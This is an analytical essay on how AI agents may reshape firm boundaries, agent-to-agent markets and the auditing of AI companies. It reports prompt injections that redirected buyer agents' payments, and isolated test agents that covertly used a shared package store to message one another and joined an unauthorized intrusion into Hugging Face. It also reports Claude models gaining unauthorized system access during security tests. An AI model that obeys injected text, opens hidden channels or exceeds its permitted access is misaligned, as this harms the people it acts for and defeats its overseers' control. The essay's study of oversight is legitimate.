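### More one-person businesses, and adopters that grow

Americans have been starting more businesses since the pandemic, and applications showed no sign in 2024 of returning to their old level. In the essay on Noahpinion, Smith links this partly to businesses without employees. Stripe Economics, the research arm of a payments company, found that such businesses grew more in industries that use more AI. But their number has been rising since 2008, helped by online platforms and changes in tax and health insurance rules, so AI can't have started the trend.

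An increase in one-person businesses would fit the dispersal view if larger firms bought their services. The increase could also mean that each owner buys less from other people. Someone who once paid a bookkeeper, a designer and a programmer might now do all three jobs with agents. The economy would then have more small firms, each doing more of its own work. Counts of new businesses can't distinguish this from a growing network of specialists.

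Companies built around AI from the start also tend to have about 25% fewer employees than their peers, according to a working paper by Kim and Koning that Smith cites. They could be doing less work, buying more of it from other firms or using agents in place of staff.

Existing companies that spend heavily on AI, however, have been hiring. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked Ramp's payment records to employment histories that the data company Revelio Labs compiles from online profiles. Two of the three researchers work at Ramp and the third at Revelio Labs. In their sample of 21,559 firms, they counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months. They compared adopters with firms that reached a similar level of AI spending per employee but started later.

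The heavy spenders paid an average of $34 per employee per month for AI. Over the first two years, their headcount was 10.2% higher and their entry-level headcount was 12% higher. Firms that spent less, about $3 per employee, showed no clear change.

AI may not have caused the growth. The heavy spenders were already growing quickly, and in three of the eleven months tested before adoption, their headcount differed from the comparison group's by more than chance would readily explain. A startup that raises money from investors might also buy AI and hire staff in the same month. The measure of heavy spending divides AI spending in the first three months by headcount before adoption, so a firm that buys AI accounts for many new recruits will look like a heavy spender.

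If AI did cause the growth, the result would support the prediction of larger firms but provide little evidence about vertical integration or concentration. The heavy spenders averaged only 27 employees, so their growth might even take business from the largest companies.

### Data that could separate the forecasts

Ramp could test one explanation with records it already has. If companies that cut freelancers also hired employees to do similar work, they were bringing it in-house in the ordinary sense. If they hired nobody and spent more on AI, they were replacing one supplier with another and directing more of the work themselves. If they paid more to agencies or specialist firms, the work stayed outside. With each company's sales as well, researchers could see whether its purchases from all other firms were rising or falling relative to its output. They should calculate this with and without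 payments to AI developers.

Smith describes a study of French firms that suggests a second test. Bergeaud and colleagues used the gradual spread of broadband in the 2000s to compare firms that got it earlier with firms that got it later. Connected firms spent more on outsourcing and employed fewer kinds of occupation. If AI leads to dispersal, it should have the same two effects. If Garicano is right, clients will outsource less, but they may still employ fewer kinds of occupation because one employee can cover several. Spending on outsourcing is therefore the more useful measure, since both views could predict fewer occupations.

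AI did not arrive town by town, so researchers would need another source of variation. Some clients forbid their law firms to use AI on certain matters, and researchers might use the dates on which clients lift these bans. The best records would come from corporate legal departments and would list who handled each matter, how many hours it took and what it cost. They would show whether work moved to in-house lawyers, even if the number of those lawyers stayed the same, and whether it moved from an expensive firm to a cheaper one.

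Broader statistics need to be compared with trends from before generative AI. *Specialization in a Knowledge Economy*, a study on the US Census Bureau's website, measures how many industries each firm produces in. That number was already falling, so a further fall would not by itself be evidence that AI is breaking firms up. In the study's model, stronger patent protection and easier patent trading explain about a fifth of the decline. The measure would also miss much of what agents do, because a manufacturer that starts drafting its own contracts would not be counted as entering the legal industry.

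## Whether agents with different owners can trade reliably

Payment records show what companies bought, but not whether an AI agent could have bought it from a stranger on good terms. The dispersal view depends on agents being able to do this cheaply. A company gains little from an agent that contacts hundreds of suppliers in a minute if it then picks the wrong one. Researchers have tested how well agents choose by building small markets and letting agents trade in them.

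### A simulated market for meals and repairs

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft. Assistant agents buy on behalf of customers, and service agents sell on behalf of restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The assistant searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

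A customer's gain from a purchase is

U = V × F − P

where P is the price, V is what the customer would pay at most to have the whole request met, and F is 1 if the purchase meets it and 0 if anything is missing. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, a correct purchase at that price gains the customer $20, and the same meal without the outdoor seating loses $20. An agent that gets one purchase in ten wrong therefore gives up a fifth of the possible gains.

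When the market gave each assistant the three best matches for its request, those running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. The assistants did worse when they had to write their own search queries and page through the results, though those running on the major developers' models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. For simple requests, these agents could already question sellers and complete a purchase, but they found it harder to find the right sellers.

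As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better. Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was, whereas Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to gather quotes from hundreds of sellers at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash did contact every business on the list, but got no clear benefit from it.

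One reason may be that every model tended to accept the first offer. Depending on the model and the market, the first offer won 60% to 100% of the time, and the third seldom won. This habit does harm when later offers are better, and real quotes differ. Suppose quotes for a repair are spread evenly between $80 and $120. The lowest of three quotes averages $90, and the lowest of nine averages $84, but an agent that contacts nine contractors and hires the first to reply pays $100 on average. Contractors also learn to compete on speed.

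A rule could fix much of this, for example by holding all offers until a deadline, as buyers do with sealed bids. The same habit would also distort a market between one company's departments, so it is no particular reason to keep work in-house.

### Sellers and customers who manipulate agents

Manipulation has more to do with ownership, because a separate seller profits from misleading the buyer. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses add invented awards, invented reviews or warnings about food poisoning at other businesses to their descriptions. Other descriptions contained prompt injections, passages written so that an agent mistakes them for instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injections often led buyers' agents to send every payment to the dishonest seller.

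Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the exact figures are out of date. In the experiment, GPT-4.1 resisted manipulation far better than the older GPT-4o, which suggests that this problem shrinks as models improve. But Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to manipulate, still took the first offer every time in some tests.

A company could test its purchasing agent before giving it a budget. Amine Allouah and colleagues built a mock online store for this kind of test, described in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). Researchers randomly vary what a shopping agent sees in the store and measure how its choices change. Different models choose differently, so the company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

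In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on real customers by letting it run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic found that the agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods but made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. The Decoder reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value.

A second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and added shops in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared, but according to The Decoder, customers could still manipulate the agent and it still made legal errors. Anthropic also kept changing the software around the model, for instance by adding a system for customer records, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better models. Tangermann's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* describes a similar kiosk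 at the *Wall Street Journal* that started with $1,000 and went broke after buying items that included a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

### When one side has the stronger model

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents trade their belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy, and the agents then haggled without asking anyone for approval. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

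Anthropic also ran the market three more times for comparison. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of getting the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the larger Opus 4.5. When the same item sold in more than one run, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for it on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences were 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it.

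People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect on prices.

Unlike a failed search, which is a waste, a worse price transfers money to the other side. It still affects the make-or-buy decision. A company that expects its agent to lose every negotiation has a reason to do the work itself or buy only at posted prices. A company that spends millions a year with suppliers can remove most of the disadvantage by renting a strong model, but only if it knows its agent is at a disadvantage.

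The trial provides less evidence about trust, because nobody had much to gain from fraud. The traders were colleagues who would meet to hand over the goods, and one developer had made all the agents.

### A market among agents with one owner

An organization can also use a market to direct agents it owns, much as Coase's department store could let its sections bid for floor space. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built such a market from agents that could each do only part of a task, such as planning or using a single tool.

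Each agent has a fixed bid and a rule for when it is willing to act. At every step, the highest bidder among the willing agents acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. An agent whose action earns a reward from the task keeps that reward.

Suppose a planner bids 2, a solver bids 3, a checker bids 4, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 3 from the solver. The solver receives 4 from the checker, and the checker collects the 10, so all three make a profit. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 4, while the other two still profit. After enough wrong answers, the checker goes bankrupt and the solver loses its customer. Losses therefore reach the agents that pass on bad work, without a manager judging each step.

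The system charges agents rent, removes bankrupt agents and makes slightly altered copies of rich ones. It sets each new agent's bid just above its rivals' bids so that the new agent gets at least one chance to act.

| Task | Market of limited agents | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (share correct) | 57.0% in the best run, 43.9% on average | One agent: 51.9% |
| Financial research (share correct) | 60% | Agents that debate: 50% |
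| Scientific research (share correct) | 8.5% on average | Self-improving agents: 1.8% on average |
| Chip design (energy and delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | One agent: 43.1 |
| Moving data between computers (cost, lower is better) | 673 on average | A coding agent that evolves its programs: 930 |

The mathematics result is weaker than it first appears, because the average run did worse than the single agent. The results on the other tasks are more encouraging. But none of the main comparisons tests the market against the arrangement it is meant to replace, an orchestrator that assigns work to the same specialists. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John 2026) reports that the markets have had only 10 to 17 agents and that the researchers still plan to compare them with other methods at equal computing budgets.

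The market also needs someone to set its rules. When Qi and colleagues raised the rent or changed the rewards, average accuracy in mathematics fell to between 39.0% and 41.8%. In a company, management would set the rent and rewards.

In *Economy of Minds*, all the agents in each market worked for one owner and ran on the same model. None of them could withhold information to benefit a different company or take what it had learned to a competitor. The paper is therefore evidence that an organization can decentralize decisions among its own agents, but not that separately owned agents would cooperate as well as these did.

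### Why adding agents often fails to help

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) collects less encouraging results on teams of agents. Cemri and colleagues (2025) found that such teams failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, depending on the system and benchmark. The agents misunderstood one another, lost context when they handed over work, or did not check results properly. These failure rates don't show that one agent would have done better. Kim and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this, and found that adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on tasks where each step of a plan depends on the last. Teams without coordination could amplify an early error up to 17 times.

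Human organizations have these problems too. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts nearly all the failures in an existing catalog, drawn from 1,642 recorded runs, into problems that organization researchers already knew.

Agents have improved since 2025, but coordination remains difficult. In early experiments in 2026, Ord found that adding agents produced about half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer, so it was not the best use of computing power. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in September 2026 that coordination among agents explained less than 10% of recent breakthroughs. According to Brown, agents that train together easily settle into working separately instead of dividing up the job.

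Agents can also coordinate when nobody wants them to. During security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared store of software packages and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the test would be graded, and 700 of the agents joined an unauthorized intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents communicated easily at scale but lacked a reliable way to correct a shared mistake and stay on the assigned task.

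None of this shows that either markets or central direction is better in general. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests asking which suits which situation. A plan whose steps depend on one another probably needs one agent, or several under tight central control. Many agents should do better on a search that splits into independent parts.

### The coordination threshold

In an essay published with their paper, *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026), Imas and colleagues argue that economic change depends on how well agents work together as well as on how skilled each one is. All three work at Google DeepMind. In their illustrative example, the output per worker of a firm with m workers, human or AI, is

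L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

where L is the workers' competence and c is how well they coordinate. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last factor is the loss from having to deal with more colleagues. Output per worker is highest when

m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1.

With c at 0.75, the best firm size is 6 workers. It rises to 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. Once c reaches 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker. The best size does not depend on L, so doubling every agent's skill would double output without giving the firm a reason to grow.

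In the model, once AI crosses the threshold, one giant AI firm takes over any large enough market, while firms that employ people can survive in small ones. Imas concludes that researchers should track coordination more closely, and expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. The paper presents these outcomes as scenarios that follow from its assumptions, and does not forecast when AI will cross the threshold.

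The argument is about firm size and concentration, not how many stages of production a firm will own, and it assumes that better coordination works only inside a firm. Imas and colleagues argue that copies of an agent might coordinate well because they share the same weights, can hand over their complete working state, and pursue a common goal. Agents at two companies that rent the same model also share weights and could technically hand over their working state, but the companies have different goals and may not want to reveal what their agents know. A network of separate firms could therefore cross the threshold too if shared weights and the ability to hand over working state matter most, while large firms have the advantage if the common goal matters most.

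### Which transaction costs have fallen and which are new

Haggling now takes people much less time. The interviews in *Project Deal* took less than ten minutes each, so 69 people spent at most eleven and a half hours in total preparing for 186 deals, or under four minutes per deal. Agents can also find suppliers easily, as the office shop showed. They are less reliable at identifying what their principals need. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had.

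Companies now have to pay for precautions that mattered less when people did the buying. A buyer's agent needs to verify that the other agent represents a real company and is authorized to make deals for it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, developed with more than 60 organizations including Mastercard and PayPal, uses digitally signed "mandates" to show that a person has authorized a payment. A signature can prove that a customer agreed to pay for a meal, but not that the restaurant won the award it advertises. The buyer must also guard its agent against manipulation and check that it isn't consistently getting bad deals from stronger agents.

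These new costs can decide whether a firm makes or buys. In the earlier example where agents lowered all the costs, the insurer would buy claims assessments only if the transaction cost was below $3 per claim. Suppose, again with invented figures, that finding suppliers and bargaining now cost $1 per claim and identity checks cost 50 cents. If dishonest suppliers deceive the insurer's agent on 1% of claims and each deception loses $200, that adds an average of $2 per claim. The total is then $3.50, so the insurer keeps the work in-house. If better defenses halve the rate of deception, the total falls to $2.50 and the insurer buys. This example leaves aside who is legally liable for the losses.

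### Separating ownership from architecture

The existing experiments can't show whether common ownership helps, because they differ in their tasks and models as well as in who owns the agents. A better test would compare four arrangements, giving each the same models, computing budget, and work, such as 1,000 insurance claims with known correct decisions.

| | One owner | Separate owners |
|---|---|---|
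| An orchestrator assigns the work | All agents share one reward, and the orchestrator can read their records | Each supplier keeps its own profit and decides what to reveal |
| Agents compete for the work | Agents bid, as in *Economy of Minds* | Suppliers make offers, as in *Magentic Marketplace* |

Researchers would compare the quality of the decisions and the full cost of reaching them, including the cost of checks. If the results differed by architecture but not by ownership, a large firm and a network of small ones could both adopt the better architecture. If agents with separate owners did worse under both architectures, researchers could use the difference to estimate the value of common ownership. They would then repeat the test with signed mandates and public records of past dealings to see how much of that difference better market rules could remove.

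The experiment would have to last long enough for hold-up to appear. Suppliers would need time to learn the insurer's rules and would then have to be free to raise their prices.

An experiment would also need real, separate owners. Telling copies of one model to act selfishly may not reproduce the behavior of rival companies, since instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference in *Project Deal*. Researchers could instead recruit a team of people for each supplier, pay each team from its own supplier's profit, and let each team choose and adjust its agent.

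## Accountability and auditing inside a large integrated organization

If common ownership prevails and one company uses its own agents for work that several companies used to share, customers, courts, regulators and outside auditors will depend on the records that company keeps and on their legal rights to see them.

### Why one owner may be easier to oversee

A customer of an integrated company knows whom to hold responsible, because the company has no supplier to blame. The company can also correct mistakes quickly, since its chief executive can have every copy of the agent stop applying a faulty rule the same evening. A company with five suppliers has to ask each of them to make the change, and its contracts may not oblige them to agree.

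One owner can also search all the records at once. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for other cases in roughly 481 million transcripts, or records of models at work. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude reviewed. The search found no other incident of similar severity. If the transcripts had been split among separate companies, those companies would first have had to agree to open their records to one another.

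But a company can hold a record without knowing what is in it. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which dated from January. Staff came across that set in August because they were assembling material for METR, an outside nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. By then, Anthropic had held the evidence for about seven months.

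Consolidation also leaves a regulator with fewer companies to learn about. A regulator with twenty examiners could assign two to each of ten insurers, but with 400 small firms, each examiner would have to cover twenty. Even if the total number of claims is the same, the examiners have fewer systems to understand when there are fewer companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single pilot exercise. METR is a small nonprofit and could hardly have done the same for hundreds of developers.

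### One claim across four firms, and inside one

If a tree falls on a parked car and the owner claims $9,000, four companies might handle the claim. An intake company's agent would collect the owner's report and photographs, an assessment company would estimate the damage, the insurer would decide what to pay, and a payment company would send the money. Alternatively, the insurer's own agents could do all of this.

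In both versions, the first estimate is $9,000. The insurer then has the assessing agent redo the estimate with cheaper, secondhand parts, and pays the new total of $6,000. The owner wants to know why. The table lists the records that an outsider with enough legal power could obtain.

| Step | Four firms | One firm |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The owner's confirmation, the intake company's copy of the report, its contract and its invoice | The owner's confirmation and the insurer's copy of the report |
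| Assessment | Both estimates, the request for the second one, the contract and the invoice, with copies at both companies | The final estimate, plus the first one and the request if the insurer kept them |
| Decision | The insurer's letter and its claim file | The insurer's letter and its claim file |
| Payment | The payment company's records and the bank's | The insurer's payment record and the bank's |

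The biggest difference is in the assessment. A separate assessment company has its own copy of the first estimate and the insurer's request to change it, so the insurer can't remove the evidence by deleting its own files. If the insurer does the assessment itself and its software saves only the latest version, nobody can recover the first estimate.

An invoice can also be evidence of how carefully someone did the work. If a proper inspection costs $35 and a quick look at the photographs costs $4, the invoice helps a regulator tell which one the insurer bought. When the insurer does the assessment itself, the price is only an accounting entry, and Williamson warned that the owner can largely set it.

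These advantages are smaller than they look in the table. The car's owner can't demand to see a contract between two companies, and would normally need a lawsuit or a regulator's help to get it. A supplier also may not complain. An assessor that loses work for refusing to lower its estimates has a reason to, but one that gets 80% of its income from the insurer may prefer to stay quiet. The second copy is therefore more dependable than the second company's willingness to object.

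A human assessor at the insurer who is told to cut estimates can also refuse, keep a copy of the instruction or tell a regulator. If agents do the assessing, perhaps only the person who wrote the instruction and a few engineers know about it.

A law can require some of the missing records. California's insurance regulations already require claim files detailed enough for an examiner to reconstruct what happened and when, even for work the insurer does itself. Legislators could require a record whenever one internal agent passes work to another, as if the two belonged to different companies. The record would include the version of the instructions in force, what each agent received and returned, and who authorized any second attempt.

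The insurer could make later tampering visible by sending an outside custodian a cryptographic hash of each record, which is a short code computed from the record's contents. Changing even one digit of the estimate would produce a different code. The custodian could then check a record against its hash without having seen the claim beforehand. Hashing wouldn't help if the insurer never made the record.

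### What the law requires of managers and directors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at companies such as Enron. Section 404 requires the management of a US-listed company to assess each year whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. An agent that approves insurance payments affects the accounts, so an auditor would want to know who can change its instructions and whether anyone approved the last change. This gives listed companies a reason to clean up at least some of what Hydari and Muzaffar call rule debt.

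The section aims to protect investors from misleading accounts, not to protect everyone an agent might harm. Suppose an insurer pays $2 billion in claims a year and its agent wrongly refuses 5,000 claims worth $1,000 each. The refused claims total $5 million, or 0.25% of the insurer's annual payouts. An auditor could reasonably decide that this is too little to mislead an investor, even though 5,000 customers have lost money. The unauthorized accounts at Wells Fargo likewise earned the bank a trivial sum relative to its size.

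Private companies don't have to comply with section 404, and under the usual rules a newly listed company doesn't have to include management's assessment until its second annual report. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic has filed the registration document for selling shares to the public.

Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large American companies are, have a broader duty, named after a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company. They can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder's suit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the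 board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. In 2023 a lower court held that corporate officers have a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility.

By analogy, an insurer's directors should probably make sure they hear about serious failures in the agents that decide its claims. But shareholders who sue have to show bad faith, which is difficult, and courts have mostly applied the duty to breaches of law rather than bad business decisions. A board that receives quarterly reports has probably done enough to avoid liability, even if those reports are reassuring and inaccurate.

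Shareholders also need evidence before they can sue. Delaware lets them inspect certain company records, but a 2025 amendment limits this mainly to formal documents such as board minutes and the material directors received. Shareholders normally couldn't see an agent's logs unless the case reached disclosure in court. Policyholders can't sue over a breach of the Caremark duty, because directors owe it to the company and its shareholders.

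Internal auditors can examine more than any of these outsiders, including agents that have no effect on the accounts. In a well-run company, they report to a committee of the board instead of to the managers they check. But small samples can easily miss rare errors. If an agent wrongly refuses one claim in 200, a random sample of 60 claims will contain no wrong refusals about 74% of the time. Auditors can now use agents to read every claim, but they still have to find all the files, which Anthropic's first search failed to do. Their reports usually stay inside the company.

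### California's law on internal use of AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual because it covers how AI developers use their own models internally. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The law protects certain employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

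A "catastrophic" risk under this law involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The wrongly refused claims fall far below that threshold, and the law doesn't cover an insurer that only rents its models. The state can keep the summaries confidential, so the public may learn only what the developer chooses to publish.

SB 53 makes developers follow their own frameworks but leaves much of the content to them. According to Mowshowitz, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, the state would have little to enforce once a model is in use inside the company. SB 53 may also not last in its present form, because a draft federal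 bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law.

### What METR could establish about Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a long assessment of its own models, covering the period up to July 15. The company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, was low. It had called the same risk "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

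Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this argument on eight claims, including that the models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop most harm that began with internal use. The safeguards include automated monitors that read agents' records after the fact, reviews of code changes, and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can access.

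METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* came out on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the process.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An assurance that depends on what models can't do weakens as models become more capable, even if nothing else at the company changes.

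The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But Jurkovic and colleagues were relying on Anthropic's description of its monitoring, which they could not check against the underlying logs in this review. They were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. The review therefore gives outsiders an informed second opinion on Anthropic's argument without independently verifying the facts behind it.

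An earlier case suggests why the facts need checking. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The evidence included a small staff survey, and Anthropic's summary of it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, partly because METR had run its own tests of the model and nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate research in a key field.

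That kind of outside evidence exists only for models that outsiders can use. The August report also covers an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release. If a consolidated company keeps its best agents for its own work, customers and independent testers will have no evidence of their own to compare with the company's account.

To its credit, Anthropic itself disclosed some of the most damaging information in the August report. For eleven months, filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' 133 million conversations. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also lists a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A less candid company could have left these failures out, and an outsider who saw only its report could not have known.

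### More access, and more redactions

Anthropic has since given METR much better access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic said it wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish but can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

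The first results appeared on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster.

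Redactions can remove details that readers need to interpret a public statement correctly. Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

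Investors accept an accountant's opinion without seeing a company's ledgers because accountants follow detailed public standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods yet exist for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so an audit of that risk rests on judgment that outsiders can't inspect. Cotra therefore wants more of the evidence made public. Anthropic is reasonably concerned that publishing evidence could help competitors, but this means the company is likely to be most reluctant to release the most useful evidence about fast progress.

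Access also doesn't give METR the power to order changes. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, is socially close to people at AI companies, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR acknowledges the social ties, though its reviews are critical enough to suggest that these ties haven't silenced it. The October terms deal with the veto but not with METR's lack of authority. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but unlike Anthropic, a bank can't end the arrangement by withdrawing an invitation.

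### When a company becomes hard to discipline

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig worry that economic power will turn into political power. This can happen through lobbying, or when officials come to rely on a company's knowledge of the technology they are trying to regulate. Calvin criticized Anthropic's draft bill for making it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei replied that the company had often supported costly safety measures and had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. In both accounts, the company has a considerable role in writing the rules that will apply to it.

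The usual reply, which has good support, is that accountability depends on how a company is governed, not on how big it is. Section 404 is stricter for larger listed companies, SB 53 places its main duties on developers with high revenue, and the biggest banks have government examiners working on site. A ten-person firm that runs thousands of agents may face none of these checks. But the checks can fail. Wells Fargo had resident federal examiners during the years when its employees opened unauthorized accounts.

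The reply also assumes that somebody can enforce the rules. Imagine a state with two million insured drivers. If an insurer with 5% of them keeps breaking the rules, the regulator can suspend its license, and 100,000 drivers will have to find another insurer. If the insurer has 60%, 1.2 million drivers will need new cover at once, and other companies may not be able to take them. The insurer's managers know this, so the threat of suspension isn't very credible, even though the law is the same.

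Organizations become hard to replace because of market concentration. An insurer that does its own intake, assessment and payment can still be easy to replace if it has many competitors, while one that outsources all three can be impossible to replace. Vertical integration mainly affects which records exist. Centralization creates a different risk, because one executive might be able to change how every agent in the company behaves without persuading thousands of employees.

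American law addresses part of the problem by requiring the largest banks to file plans for their own orderly wind-down. A similar plan for an insurer would name the companies that could take over its policies and list the agents, instructions and claim records they would need. The plan would make the threat of suspension more credible only if those companies could run or replace the insurer's agents within days.

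## Accountability and auditing across a market of agents

A regulator can suspend a small claims-assessment company without leaving a million drivers uninsured, so spreading the work across small companies would remove one of the main problems with a dominant insurer. But the evidence about any one claim would then be divided among several companies, and perhaps none of them would know everything that happened.

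### Why a market may be easier to oversee

When companies divide work between them, each handover leaves records on both sides, and agents that buy many small tasks would leave many more. Customers can also act on a suspicion without proving it. An insurer that distrusts an assessment company can send next month's claims to a rival, or send the same claim to two assessors without telling either. At $18 per assessment, repeating the assessment for 2% of 10,000 claims a year would cost $3,600.

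These comparisons work best if the assessors make different mistakes. Suppose two assessors each get 5% of claims wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same claim only 0.25% of the time, so a comparison will expose nearly every error. If both rent the same model, and it causes four-fifths of their errors, they will be wrong together about 4% of the time, and a comparison will expose only about a fifth of each assessor's errors.

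Other companies also have reasons to check the assessor's work. A rival that lost the contract gains by showing that the assessor's estimates are wrong, and an insurer covering the assessor's mistakes will want to see the assessor's records before setting a premium.

But these checks mostly serve whoever pays for the work. An assessor whose estimates are too low may suit the insurer, and the driver who loses money isn't the assessor's customer. Competition among assessors could even push estimates down. Drivers can leave the insurer, but most claim too rarely to notice a pattern.

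### How responsibility splits along the chain

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, treat accountability as an arrangement in which someone explains their conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, that can judge it and impose consequences. Holding anyone to account has always been difficult when "many hands" contributed to an outcome. AI services make it harder because each supplier still runs its own part and can change it at any time. Some universities, for example, bought exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition. A company at one end of such a chain may know little about suppliers only one or two steps away, a limit the paper calls the accountability horizon.

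Suppose a driver claims $4,000 for hail damage, and the insurer refuses to pay because an outside company's agent found no dents. Five parties contributed to the refusal.

| Party | What it did | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Released a version that reads blurry photographs less well | Requests and answers, but not what happened to the claim |
| Agent builder | Told the agent to treat unclear damage as no damage | Its own instructions and test results |
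| Orchestrator | Compressed the photographs to save money | Which company sent what to which |
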